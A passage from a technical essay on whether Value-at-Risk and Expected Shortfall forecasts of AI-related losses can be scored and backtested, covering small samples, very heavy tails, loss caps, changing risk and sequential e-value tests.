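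Choosing among good methods was even harder. Three methods assumed the correct distribution of shocks and differed only in how they estimated the tail. On the log score, each beat the others between 40% and 60% of the time, so 250 observations gave almost no basis for ranking them.

The choice of score also affected which errors were easy to detect. One method assumed symmetric Student's t shocks and gave an ES that was too high. The optimal forecaster beat it in 95% of samples on the square-root score, but in only 84% on the log score. Another method assumed normal shocks and gave an ES that was a third too low. The optimal forecaster beat that one in 85% of samples on the square-root score and 89% on the log score. This fits the earlier example, in which the log score penalized forecasts that were too low more heavily.

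Nolde and Ziegel examine one of the 1,000 samples closely. Its 250 test days contained no period of high volatility and were calmer than the data used to fit the models. The optimal forecaster came last of the ten on both scores. The method with normal shocks, which had come last in the long simulation, came first. Its average ES was 0.73, compared with 1.15 for the optimal forecaster.

This is the quiet-period result in a realistic setting, and the calibration tests did not guard against it. The simple two-sided test of VaR and ES rejected the optimal forecaster and passed the method with normal shocks. For VaR at level 0.99, eight of the ten forecasters had no exceedances, so the two-sided test couldn't be computed for them. That should not be very surprising, since a correct forecaster has an 8% chance of no exceedances in 250 independent days at that level.

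Nolde and Ziegel blame the mismatch between the data used to fit the models and the data used to test them. An AI insurer could easily face the same problem if it fits a model to a period with many incidents and tests it on a period with few, or the other way round.

Nolde and Ziegel consider 1,000 observations necessary for fairly stable rankings. At level 0.975, that sample would contain about 25 expected exceedances. Quarterly forecasts at level 0.95 would take 500 quarters, or 125 years, to produce as many. Even that is probably too short for AI losses, because the simulated shocks had much lighter tails than a Pareto distribution with an index of 1.5.

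Fissler and colleagues found a much higher share of conclusive wins with 250 observations, but they tested an easier case. An AI insurer could expect a similar result only if its forecasts differed as clearly from the benchmark's and its losses were as well behaved.

### How much data a calibration test needs

A calibration test should rarely reject correct forecasts and often reject wrong ones. The share of correct forecasts it rejects is called its size, and the share of wrong forecasts it rejects is called its power. Both can be worse when the record is short.

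Dimitriadis and Bayer (2018), in *Regression Based Expected Shortfall Backtesting*, measured how often tests rejected correct forecasts, using 10,000 simulated records for each of several models of daily returns, at the equivalent of level 0.975. The intended rate was 5%. Nolde and Ziegel's simple test rejected correct forecasts 22% to 29% of the time with 250 observations, and 6% to 8% of the time with 5,000.

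Dimitriadis and Bayer propose tests that fit a straight line relating the ES of the outcomes to the ES forecasts. If the forecasts are right, the line has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Because ES can't be scored alone, they estimate a line for VaR at the same time, using the equivalent of the log score. At first, their two main tests also rejected correct forecasts too often, 17% to 26% of the time with 250 observations. Estimating the standard errors in a way that allows for the VaR line being wrong reduced this to between 4% and 10%.

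That is an improvement, but it would be hard to use on quarterly AI losses. The two lines have four coefficients to estimate, and only one exceedance is expected in twenty quarters. If an insurer reports the same ES every quarter, the data can't separate the intercept from the slope. Dimitriadis and Bayer also offer a version that fixes the slope at 1 and tests only the intercept, which avoids this second problem.

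In their study of power, tests based on exceedance residuals could hardly detect a forecaster who reported VaR and ES for the wrong level, even with 2,500 observations. The intercept test did detect this error. A's forecast has the same error, because a VaR of $10 million and an ES of $30 million are the true values at a level of 0.86 instead of 0.95.

Another approach lets the tester check the record after every period without inflating the number of false alarms. Wang, Wang and Ziegel introduced this method, called e-backtesting, which works like a series of bets against the forecaster. For each quarter the tester calculates

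E = 1{x > v}(x − v) / [(1−α)(e − v)].

The tester starts with $1 and each quarter bets a share s of the current total, which multiplies that total by 1 − s + sE. If the forecasts are right, E averages 1, so the bets are fair and there is at most a 5% chance that the total ever reaches $20. If it does, the tester rejects the forecasts.

For A the denominator is 0.05 × 20, or 1, so a loss of x (in $ millions) above A's VaR gives E = x − 10. With a stake of 5%, the tester loses 5% of the money in a quiet quarter, while a loss of $100 million multiplies the money by 5.45 and a loss of $400 million multiplies it by 20.45. One loss of $400 million in the first quarter would therefore be enough to reject A. The betting test can reject A this quickly because it compares the loss with a limit that A's forecast fixes in advance. The same loss could never decide a Diebold-Mariano test between A and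 B, because that test estimates the normal spread from a record that includes the severe loss.

The time such a test takes depends on the error in the forecast. In *On E-Backtesting*, Oestmann and Dickhaus (2026) simulated independent losses and counted the observations needed to reject a forecast that is too low. They recommend thresholds below 20, because thresholds that guarantee a limit on false rejections are very cautious in practice. The table gives the number of observations needed for 80% power at level 0.95 with a threshold of 3.5. That threshold rejected correct forecasts in less than 4% of simulated records with normal or Student's t losses.

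| Error in the forecast | Normal losses | Student's t losses, 5 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| VaR and ES both half the true value | 33 | 50 |
| VaR and ES both 20% too low | 197 | 491 |
| VaR and ES both 10% too low | 974 | 2,446 |
| VaR right, ES exceeds it by half the true amount | 722 | 867 |

In the first row, an error as large as A's takes 50 quarterly observations, or twelve and a half years, to detect with the heavier-tailed losses. The errors in the other rows take much longer. An error of 10% would take more than 600 years. If the insurer has the right VaR and only the ES is too low, as in the last row, it would take more than 200 years.

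In most of these simulations, heavier tails required more data. One reason is that halving a VaR forecast causes fewer extra exceedances when the tail is heavy. Normal losses centred on zero exceed half the true VaR in 21% of periods, compared with only 14% in the running example. The Student's t losses in the right-hand column have five degrees of freedom and therefore a tail index of 5, so even they are much milder than the losses in the running example.

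Higher levels also require more data, so a regulator who chooses an extreme level because catastrophes matter most makes the forecasts nearly impossible to check. At level 0.999, with a tail index of 5, Oestmann and Dickhaus needed 1,896 observations to detect forecasts that were half the true values. When the VaR forecast was right and the ES forecast exceeded it by only a tenth of the true amount, 6,000 observations weren't enough, because only six were expected to exceed VaR.

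### What a short record can still show

A few years of data can be enough to reject a forecast that is far too low. Suppose an insurer in the running example reports a VaR of $5 million, a quarter of the true value. Losses exceed it in 40% of quarters, so twenty quarters contain eight exceedances on average instead of one. The binomial test rejects this forecast 98% of the time, compared with 31% for A.

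This is useful for AI losses, because the worst forecasts may well be wrong by a factor of four or more. The regulator can catch them by counting exceedances, without a benchmark or an estimate of the tail index, provided that somebody records the losses.

A forecast that is too high is much harder to detect. Suppose an insurer reports a VaR of $40 million. If that is correct, the chance of no exceedance in twenty quarters is 36%. If the true VaR is only $20 million, the chance is 70%. A record with no exceedances is therefore about twice as likely when the forecast is double the true VaR as when it is correct, which is only weak evidence that the forecast is too high. Even if losses above $40 million were impossible, such a record would be only 2.8 times as likely as under a correct forecast.

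A regulator would need 59 quarters without an exceedance, or almost fifteen years, to reject quarterly VaR forecasts at level 0.95 as too high at the usual 5% significance. For annual forecasts at level 0.995, the regulator would need 598 years without one.

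## How very heavy tails break the score and the test

More data makes up for a shortage of exceedances only if the average score converges as the record grows. The speed of convergence depends on the tail index, and if the index is 1 or less, the average never converges.

The problem comes from the way a severe loss enters the score. If the loss x is above both VaRs, the difference between A's and B's log scores is

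d = x(1/e_A − 1/e_B) + terms that don't depend on x.

As before, the slope is 1/60 for ES forecasts of $30 million and $60 million. In other scores from the Fissler-Ziegel class, g(x) cancels because it appears in both forecasters' scores, and the slope is H′(e_A) − H′(e_B), which is zero only if the two ES forecasts are equal. Coelho (2026) concludes in *Comparing tail forecasts* that the difference between the two forecasters' scores is unbounded throughout the class whenever their ES forecasts differ. The score difference therefore has the same tail index as the loss.

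| Tail index | ES as a multiple of VaR | Variance of the score difference | Data needed to halve the error in the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | Finite | 4 times as much |
| 2 | 2 | Infinite | Just over 4 times |
| 1.5 | 3 | Infinite | 8 times |
| 1.1 | 11 | Infinite | About 2,000 times |
| 1 or less | ES is infinite | Undefined | No amount is enough |

The last column follows from how fast the error in an average of n differences shrinks. When the tail index a is between 1 and 2, the error is proportional to n^(1/a − 1), which shrinks much more slowly than the usual 1/√n if a is close to 1.

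### When the mean is infinite

If the tail index is 1 or less, ES is infinite. The expected score difference between any two finite ES forecasts is then also infinite, and it favours the higher forecast. In expectation, a forecast of $60 trillion scores better than one of $60 million, and $120 trillion scores better than both, so no finite forecast is best.

The tester's output wouldn't reveal this, because every real record has a finite average. With an index of 0.7, that average typically grows by a factor of 2.7 each time the record becomes ten times as long. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, prove that the Diebold-Mariano statistic doesn't keep growing in this case, so even an unlimited record doesn't guarantee that the test will detect a difference. They propose multiplying the statistic by the average absolute difference, which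 grows without limit.

VaR still exists, and a regulator can still score it. The VaR scores in Nolde and Ziegel need only a unique VaR and a function g for which g(x) has a finite mean. A logarithm works for every Pareto distribution:

S(v, x) = (1−α) log v + 1{x > v}(log x − log v).

The scores for VaR forecasts of $10 million and $20 million never differ by more than 0.66. A loss of $100 billion produces the same difference as a loss of $20 million.

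### When only the variance is infinite

The running example has a tail index of 1.5, so ES exists, but the normal approximation behind the Diebold-Mariano test isn't justified, no matter how long the record is.

Frederiksen and colleagues show that, as the record grows, the statistic approaches the ratio of two related variables, neither of them normal, because the few largest differences dominate both the sum and the measure of spread. They simulated 10,000 series in which the true mean difference was zero and applied a two-sided test at the 5% level. When extreme values were equally likely on both sides, the test rejected between 3% and 8% of the time, which is tolerable. The next table gives the false rejections when nine in ten extreme values fell on the same side.

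| Tail index | Standard test, 1,000 observations | Standard test, 100,000 observations | Subsampling, 1,000 observations | Subsampling, 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

Comparisons of ES are more lopsided than that, because every extreme difference favours the higher ES. Most records contain fewer huge losses than the long-run rate implies, so the statistic tends to favour the lower forecast. A value below −1.645 counts as a conclusive win for the lower forecast. Even if the forecasters are equally good, the statistic averages −0.76 at an index of 1.5 and −5.9 at 1.1, according to the formula in Frederiksen and colleagues for independent differences with all the extremes on one side.

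The proposed remedy is subsampling. The tester computes the statistic for every run of consecutive observations of a fixed shorter length, about 1.5 times the square root of the full length, and uses the spread of those values instead of the normal distribution. This works well at a tail index of 1.5 with thousands of observations. Twenty quarters of data contain only fifteen overlapping runs of six quarters. If all twenty quarters are quiet, the statistic is −2.4 for each run and −4.5 for the full record, so the tester still concludes that the lower forecast is better.

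The choice of test can change a practical conclusion. Frederiksen and colleagues compared ten methods of forecasting VaR for the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar, over 6,333 days. By the standard test, one volatility model beat all nine rivals. With subsampling, they couldn't conclude that any of the elaborate methods beat simple forecasts from a moving window of past returns. Although these were forecasts of VaR alone, they rose and fell with volatility, so the gap between two forecasts could be heavy-tailed. VaR forecasts that scale with a firm's use of AI could have the same problem if that use jumps.

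With an index above 2, the variance is finite and the normal approximation eventually becomes accurate, but this can take a long time. At an index of 2.5, the standard bound on its error shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the record's length, so halving the bound takes sixteen times as much data. Subsampling has little downside here, since Frederiksen and colleagues found that it detected real differences about as often as the standard test.

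### Why no test can favour the lower ES

If A's forecast, a VaR of $10 million and an ES of $30 million, is exactly right, A's expected log score is 0.013 lower than B's. With a slope of 1/60, adding a 1 in 10,000 chance each quarter of an $8 billion loss raises A's expected score relative to B's by 8,000 / 60 / 10,000, or 0.0133, which is just enough to give B the better expected score.

A record of twenty quarters has a 99.8% chance of not containing the event, so the tester sees practically the same data whether A or B is better. A test that rarely passes A when B is better must therefore rarely pass A even when A is better. A longer record doesn't help, because the added event can always be rarer and larger.

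Coelho turns this into a theorem. If a test wrongly favours the lower ES at most 5% of the time under every loss distribution with a finite mean, it also favours the lower ES at most 5% of the time when the lower ES really is better. Requiring both VaR forecasts to be nearly right doesn't change the result.

A tester can show the reverse, that the lower ES forecast was worse, without assuming anything about the tail, because counting a huge loss as a smaller one only weakens the evidence against the lower forecast. Coelho tried this on pairs of forecasting models for seven stock indices. The test never succeeded within a 250-day window, but over full periods of roughly 3,600 to 5,500 days it succeeded for 48% of pairs at level 0.975.

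An AI insurer whose ES is below the benchmark's therefore can't get a green verdict from the data alone. If a Diebold-Mariano test gives it one, the verdict depends on an assumption about unobserved losses. Coelho recommends that anyone who wants to reward a lower ES state the largest loss they assume is possible. This seems right, and for AI losses that assumption would probably be more controversial than the test.

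### Tail indices of operational and cyber losses

The Hill estimator is the usual way to estimate a tail index, a. It divides each of the k largest losses by the smallest of them, averages the logarithms of these ratios, and inverts the result. Its standard error is about a/√k. An estimate of 1.5 from the 25 largest losses therefore has a standard error of 0.3 and a 95% interval from about 0.9 to 2.1. That interval includes tail indices for which the mean is infinite, for which only the variance is infinite, and for which both are finite.

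Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, suggest using roughly the largest 1% to 5% of losses, so using 25 tail losses would require a record of 500 to 2,500 losses. They also suggest checking whether the estimate stays stable as k, the number of tail losses used, changes, though for some data it never does. They also collect published estimates, including these.

| Losses | Estimated tail index |
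|---|---|
| Operational losses at banks, eight business lines | 0.7 to 1.2 |
| Cyber losses | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Nuclear power accidents | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Cost overruns in information technology projects | Can be 1 or less |
| Earthquake losses | 0.6 to 1.5 |

Operational losses come from fraud, errors and failed systems, so they are perhaps the closest to the losses an AI agent could cause inside a firm. In 2004, Moscadelli estimated eight tail indices for operational losses from data the Basel Committee had collected from banks. Six were below 1, which implies an infinite mean, but only two were significantly below it. Nešlehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin discussed in 2006 what an infinite mean would imply for managing such risks.

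The cyber estimates in the table come from Eling and Wirfs (2019) and Eling and Schnell (2020). *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also reports Hill estimates below 1, for losses from 2008 to 2020 across most business sectors, and warns that cyber risk may be uninsurable as a result.

Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, find a similar index but are much less worried by it. They used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 events that hit at least two organizations. An event ten times as large was about 5.5 times as rare, which gives a tail index of 0.74. They extrapolate that an event a hundred times the size of the largest in their data, costing around $200 billion, would happen once in 206 years on average. They consider that bearable because natural disasters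 have cost as much. But the standard deviation across their resampled estimates is 621 years, so the 206-year estimate is too uncertain to use for setting capital.

This index may not apply to money, because Henderson and colleagues measured events by the number of victims, partly because insured losses stop at policy limits. If ten times as many victims meant only five times as much money, the index for money would be about 1.06, and ES would exist. Such a relationship is plausible, since they cite evidence that the loss per record falls as data breaches get larger.

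The other reason is the choice of curve. A lognormal distribution and a power law with a cut-off, both of which have a finite mean and variance, fitted slightly better than the pure power law, though not significantly. The 150 events are therefore compatible with an infinite ES and also with losses for which the standard test would work given enough data. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* acknowledges that nobody can be sure a real dataset comes from an infinite-mean model.

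Checking the largest amounts by hand helps to some extent, because one mistyped amount among them could noticeably change the estimate. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) describes a manual check of every amount above €40,000, the top 1.8%, in a database of cybercrime complaints.

No estimate of the tail index seems to exist for AI losses in money. MIT's incident tracker covers about 1,500 incidents and ten kinds of harm, but it rates severity on an ordered scale (*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, 2026). A rating one step higher doesn't correspond to any fixed multiple of dollars, so nobody can compute a tail index from the ratings. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect heavy tails, because small random changes near a critical threshold can cause a sudden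 large transition in an AI system, but this mechanism doesn't give a value for the tail index.

The index probably also depends on what the forecast covers. A refund agent at one retailer can't pay out more than its payment system allows. But *Underwriting the Agent Economy* reports that more than 80% of deployments depend on three model providers, so one fault could hit thousands of firms at once. Losses across the whole economy could therefore have a much heavier tail, and an index below 1 wouldn't be surprising.

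### Capping the losses

Chen and Wang address the objection that money is finite, so no loss can have an infinite mean. They reply that infinite-mean models often fit the observed losses better. Any cap on losses makes the mean and variance finite. If the cap is known, Coelho's impossibility result no longer applies either, because the score difference then has a known range. But ES may then depend on the cap, as this table shows for a VaR of $20 million at level 0.95.

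| Largest possible loss | ES, index 1.5 | ES, index 1 | ES, index 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $54 million | $98 million | $169 million |
| $100 billion | $59 million | $190 million | $812 million |
| $100 trillion | $60 million | $328 million | $6.8 billion |

With a tail index of 1.5, the cap hardly affects ES. With an index of 0.7, raising the cap from $1 billion to $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, multiplies ES by 40. Two forecasters could agree about every loss anyone is likely to see and still report ES figures that differ by that factor because they chose different caps. Replacing the far tail with a lighter one has the same drawback, because someone has to decide where the lighter tail starts.

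A cap also does little to improve the normal approximation unless losses reach the cap. In the running example, losses exceed $50 million about once in 79 quarters but exceed $1 billion only once in about 7,000 quarters, or 1,800 years. Until a record contains many losses near the cap, the score differences behave much as if there were no cap.

Capping losses therefore suits an insurer whose contract sets a limit that both forecasters know. A regulator who wants to know the total harm would have to set the cap by guessing the most harm AI could do, and the ES forecast may mostly reflect that guess.

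### Why no score can grade the worst possible loss

No score can grade forecasters' answers if we instead ask them directly for the largest possible loss or the tail index, as Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) prove in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*.

They call these quantities max-functionals. When two distributions are mixed, a max-functional takes the larger of their two values, whatever the proportions. Suppose a firm has a 99% chance of being in a position where it can lose at most $1 billion, and a 1% chance of being in one where it can lose up to $100 billion. Its largest possible loss is $100 billion, and it would still be $100 billion if the 1% were one in a billion. The tail index works the same way, because the heavier tail always dominates far enough out. (The heavier tail has the smaller index, so the index is strictly a min-functional, but the same proofs apply.)

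The argument that ruled out a score for ES doesn't work here, because if two distributions have the same largest loss, so does every mixture of them. Brehmer and Strokorb use a different contradiction. If a strictly consistent score existed, a forecast of $1 billion would have the lower expected penalty in the $1 billion position, and a forecast of $100 billion would have the lower one in the $100 billion position. In a mixture of the two positions, as the probability of the $100 billion position rises from 0 to 1, the difference between the expected penalties changes linearly and switches sign, so the two forecasts tie at some probability in between. But the largest loss in that mixture is $100 billion, so the $100 billion forecast should have a strictly lower expected penalty.

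Reporting VaR as well solved the problem for ES. For max-functionals, no finite list of additional quantities is enough, provided that each quantity in the list is elicitable and the list changes continuously as distributions are mixed. (They also require that the possible values of the list fill some region, however small.)

Suppose such a list did determine the largest loss. If we mix two distributions whose lists differ in only one entry, that entry moves smoothly from one value to the other and the others don't change, while the largest loss stays the same. Repeating this for each entry shows that the largest loss is constant across a whole region of possible lists. If we then mix a tiny amount of any other distribution into one from that region, the list barely changes, so it stays in the region and the largest loss can't change. But the mixture's largest loss must be at least as large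 as that of the distribution we added. So no distribution could have a largest loss above the constant, which is impossible if losses have no upper limit.

Asking forecasters for the whole distribution doesn't help either. A proper scoring rule gives the lowest expected penalty to a forecaster who reports the true distribution. Taillardat and colleagues had already found that one popular rule barely penalizes a wrong tail, even with extra weight on extreme outcomes. Brehmer and Strokorb show that every proper rule has this weakness. If a forecaster mixes a share λ of a wrong distribution into the true one, the expected penalty rises by at most λ/(1−λ) times a fixed amount.

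In the running example, let λ be one in a million and let the wrong distribution be a Pareto with the same minimum but an index of 1.1. The forecaster's tail index drops from 1.5 to 1.1, but the score hardly changes, and ES at level 0.95 changes by less than $1,000. The two forecasts should therefore get almost equal ES scores, but anyone who wanted to know about the extreme tail would be badly misled.

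This failure is more fundamental than the one Coelho describes. If the mean is finite, the joint score would eventually favour the true ES, though no tester could say in advance how many quarters that would take. For the worst possible loss, even an infinite record wouldn't help, because the expected scores can't identify the right answer.

Observation can still refute some claims about the worst case. For example, a single loss above $10 billion would disprove the claim that AI can't cause one. But no record could refute the claim that AI might one day cause a loss of $100 trillion, or show that $50 trillion would have been a better answer. A forecaster who believes such a catastrophe is possible can make a claim that can be scored by giving a probability, such as a 0.1% chance that AI losses exceed $100 billion in 2027. Squared error is strictly consistent for that probability because it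 is the mean of a yes-or-no outcome, although a useful comparison could take centuries. The forecaster can also still use the tail index in the model behind an ES forecast, which Brehmer and Strokorb expect to be its main use in practice. A regulator can then score the resulting ES forecast.

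## What happens when AI risk changes during the test

The running example has so far used the same loss distribution in every quarter. AI losses are unlikely to be that steady, because the technology and the amount of use both keep changing. A comparison of two forecasters still works when losses change, as long as one forecaster's advantage over the other stays about the same. If that advantage changes, the forecaster who did better last year may do worse next year, and the test can pick the wrong one.

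### Changing losses and changing advantages

A tester scores each forecast against the loss in the period it covers, so a forecaster can raise its forecasts as AI use grows. Suppose the scale of losses doubles at the start of every year, while the tail index stays at 1.5. Forecaster B always reports the true VaR and ES, and forecaster A always reports the previous year's true values. In a year when the true values are $20 million and $60 million, A reports $10 million and $30 million. Forecaster A in the earlier examples could therefore be repeating B's forecasts from a year earlier.

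After five such doublings, losses are 32 times their original size, but A's expected log score is still 0.026 worse than B's every quarter, so comparing A with B is no harder than before.

When losses are growing, an outdated VaR understates the risk by an amount that rises steeply with the delay in updating it. If losses grow smoothly and double each year, the chance that a loss exceeds an old VaR is 5% × g^1.5, where g is the factor by which losses have grown since that VaR was set.

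| Age of the forecast | VaR as a share of the true value | Chance of an exceedance | Expected log score, compared with B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 84% | 6.5% | 0.001 worse |
| Two quarters | 71% | 8.4% | 0.005 worse |
| One year | 50% | 14% | 0.026 worse |
| Two years | 25% | 40% | 0.164 worse |

The scoring penalty for a year-old forecast is about twenty times that for a three-month-old one. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a client's risk can change materially between the start of a policy and its renewal. An insurer that updates its forecasts only at renewal could be relying on forecasts almost a year old by the end of the policy.

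The comparison becomes misleading when growth stops. Suppose a third forecaster, F, always reports twice the figures that were true a year earlier. While losses double each year, F is exactly right and leads A by 0.026 a quarter. After three years, better safeguards stop the growth. A's year-old figures are now right, F's are twice the true values, and A leads by 0.013 a quarter. At the end of the fifth year, F's expected average over the whole record is still better by 0.011, although A has been the better forecaster for two years. Losses would have to stay flat for about six years before A had the better average.

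Nolde and Ziegel judge forecasters by the long-run limit of the average expected score difference. They consider it a weak assumption that this limit exists, because it requires only slightly more than the average eventually keeping the same sign. But no finite stretch of time affects the limit, so if losses stay flat for ever, it favours A whatever happened in the first five years. The forecaster favoured by the limit is guaranteed an advantage in every period only if the expected difference never changes.

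The limit may also not exist. If two forecasters take turns leading by the same amount, first for one year, then for two, four, eight and so on, the average difference between their scores keeps switching between positive and negative without settling.

Choe and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* that Giacomini and White's theory, which allows for changing data, restricts forecasters to a fixed-length window of past data. An insurer that keeps adding new claims to its model without dropping old ones doesn't meet this condition. Even when the conditions hold, a regulator can learn from a Diebold-Mariano test only which forecaster was better on average over the record, not which was better at the end.

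### Evidence that AI risk is changing

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* compares growth in AI incidents and AI use from 2023 to 2025. Its incident index rose by roughly 100% a year and its usage index by roughly 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years.

The incident index averages four series: generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, disclosures by OpenAI, and disclosures by Anthropic, such as the number of accounts it banned. Each series is measured relative to its 2023 level where data exist. The usage index combines users of Google's Gemini, users of ChatGPT, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text and other data that models process, and companies' spending on access to models. Spending counts double because the other series mostly reflect consumer use.

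The size of the fall depends on which series one compares.

| Incidents | Use | Years | Incidents per unit of use, as a share of the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full index | Full index | 2023–2025 | 20% |
| AI Incident Database | Companies' spending | 2023–2025 | 9% |
| Lawsuits | Companies' spending | 2023–2025 | 12% |
| OpenAI's moderation actions and reports | ChatGPT messages | 2024–2025 | 88% |

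The direction is fairly robust, since the ratio falls in 44 of the 45 versions that leave out one or two series. The exception uses only the companies' disclosures, which contain hardly any data for 2023.

But leaving out a series doesn't remove a bias that several series share. According to the report, underreporting may be growing as AI failures become less newsworthy. If the share of incidents reported had fallen by four fifths, the true rate would not have changed. The incident index also mixes actual harms with prevented ones and with allegations in court. A company that invests more in detecting misuse will report more of it. The analysis uses only three annual figures, and the report labels it descriptive.

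None of this measures losses in money. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites individual cases to support its view that the largest losses per incident are growing. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. In 2025 the Minnesota solar company Wolf River Electric was suing Google over false statements by Google's AI search feature, which allegedly cost the solar company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. These cases don't establish a trend, and the largest known loss would tend to grow anyway as incidents become more numerous. If the distribution of loss sizes stays the same, with a tail index of 1.5, nearly four times as many incidents make the largest loss about 2.4 times as large. Still, agents with more authority could plausibly cause larger losses.

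There is good evidence that AI risk is changing, but poor evidence on how fast VaR and ES are changing. Both measures could be rising even while each use of AI becomes safer.

### Forecasting loss per unit of use

One remedy is to forecast the loss per unit of exposure, such as per $1,000 of refunds an agent handles, so that old data remain useful as the business grows. But the right adjustment depends on how extra use causes extra losses. Suppose a firm's VaR is $20 million and its AI use grows 4.5-fold in a year, as the usage index roughly did.

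| Effect of the extra use | VaR a year later |
|---|---|
| Twice as many incidents of the same sizes, as in the incident index | $32 million |
| 4.5 times as many incidents of the same sizes | $55 million |
| The same number of incidents, each 4.5 times as large | $90 million |

If severe incidents are independent and a quarter rarely contains more than one, multiplying their number by N multiplies VaR by N^(1/a). With an index a of 1.5, doubling the number of incidents raises VaR by only 59%. A forecaster who holds VaR per unit of use constant gets the figure in the last row, which could be nearly three times too high. The regulator should therefore publish one set of exposure figures for everyone and let each forecaster decide how losses scale with them.

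Dividing the loss, VaR and ES by the same exposure doesn't change how forecasts compare under the log score, just as changing the currency unit doesn't. But if the forecasters don't know the exposure beforehand, scoring their forecasts per unit of use leaves out their mistakes about how much the client will use AI.

That approach is fair to an insurer that charges by use. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends tying premiums to use where possible, partly because a company's use often jumps when it moves from a pilot to full production. The approach is less suitable for a regulator who wants to know whether the insurer can pay all its claims, because an unexpected jump in use can bankrupt an insurer as easily as an unexpectedly high accident rate.

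AI also lacks a good general unit of exposure. Newer models can process far more text for a small gain in performance, so the amount of text overstates the growth in useful work. Spending understates that growth when prices fall. Exposure is easier to measure for the retailer's refund agent, because the retailer already records the dollar value of refunds.

### Rolling comparisons

Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi designed a fluctuation test for cases where the better forecaster may change. The tester calculates a Diebold-Mariano statistic over a window of fixed length, moves the window forward one period at a time, and looks for windows in which one forecaster clearly leads. The threshold is higher than for a single test because checking many windows makes it more likely that one forecaster will appear to lead by chance.

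In the example with A and F, a window covering only the fourth and fifth years would exclude the period when F was better. With enough data, it would show that A had become the better of the two.

Eight quarters are not enough data. There is a 66% chance that they contain no loss above the true VaR. If A competes with B over eight quarters, there is a 30% chance that every loss is below A's VaR, which gives A the better score in every quarter. B can pass even the ordinary threshold of 1.645 only if at least three losses exceed A's VaR, which happens in about 9% of windows. A shorter window reflects changes in risk more closely but contains even fewer severe losses. For quarterly AI losses, I doubt that any window is both short enough to keep up with changes in the technology and long enough to measure the tail.

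### Tests that a regulator can check every quarter

A regulator worried that AI risk may change will want to check the results as they arrive, but ordinary tests give more false alarms when used this way. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated testers who could stop at any time and found that common tests with an intended error rate of 5% could reject a true hypothesis up to 15% of the time.

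Their alternative uses e-values, which work like the payouts in the earlier betting test of ES. An e-value is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. Here, though, Henzi and Ziegel compare two forecasters who each give a probability for a yes-or-no event.

Let the event be a loss above A's VaR. A gives it a probability of 5%. B's figures imply 14.1%, if both forecasters assume the Pareto tail. Under squared error, the two do equally well if the true probability is halfway between these, at 9.6%. The hypothesis that A is at least as good as B therefore means that the true probability is no higher than 9.6%. The bet that grows fastest if B is right multiplies the tester's money by

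- 14.1 / 9.6, or 1.48, if the loss exceeds A's VaR
- 85.9 / 90.4, or 0.95, if it doesn't.

The tester starts with $1 and has $0.95 left after a quarter without an exceedance. If the next quarter has a loss of $15 million, the total rises to 0.95 × 1.48, or $1.40. As before, the tester rejects the hypothesis if the total ever reaches $20, and the chance of a false rejection is at most 5%.

This guarantee holds even when risk changes, because each bet only has to be fair given what was known at the start of that quarter. Losses can grow, and both forecasters can change their methods. The guarantee requires no assumption about stationarity or a limit.

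However, the hypothesis requires A to be at least as good as B in every quarter, so rejecting it shows only that B was better in some quarters. Choe and Ramdas argue that hardly anyone would believe such a hypothesis about two unrelated forecasters. They instead test the average difference in scores so far, and give a range for it that remains valid however often the tester checks the results. They compared the website FiveThirtyEight with Las Vegas betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. From about the 10,000th game onwards, the range showed that the betting odds had been better on average.

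Their main method needs scores with known upper and lower bounds, but the joint score for VaR and ES has no upper bound. They offer a version for unbounded scores, but it relies on large samples. A regulator could use the main method for exceedance probabilities, or for VaR alone with the logarithmic score, since the difference between the scores of two given VaR forecasts is then bounded. The result would still be an average over the past, so in the example with A and F, it could correctly favour F long after A had become the better forecaster.

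### Recent extensions for Expected Shortfall

Sequential tests for ES mostly check a single forecaster. The betting test in *E-backtesting* (Wang, Wang and Ziegel, 2022) is designed to work without a model of the losses. Ruodu Wang suggests using the same idea outside banking, for any quantity that has a suitable statistic for such a test.

The method suits a changing technology, but its guarantee depends on a correct VaR forecast. Suppose an insurer reports the true ES of $60 million but a VaR of $10 million when the true VaR is $20 million. The tester's bets then return $1.13 per dollar on average instead of the fair $1, so the tester may eventually reject a correct ES.

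Wang and Yu (2026), in *E-Backtesting Expected Shortfall without Value-at-Risk Forecasts under Time-series Models*, remove the need for a VaR forecast. They calculate the tester's winnings for every VaR that remains plausible and use the lowest result, so an error in VaR can't create false evidence. However, one version of their method needs independent losses from an unchanging distribution, plus a separate sample for estimating VaR. The other lets the average and volatility change, but only according to a standard model of financial returns with fixed parameters. Nobody has shown that AI losses follow such a model, and a new generation of AI could well change the parameters.

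A simpler test would count losses above the ES forecast, because losses exceed a correct ES at most 5% of the time at level 0.95. Wang and Yu note that this test misses errors in the size of the largest losses. In the running example, an insurer could report an ES of $20 million, a third of the true value, and losses would still exceed it only 5% of the time.

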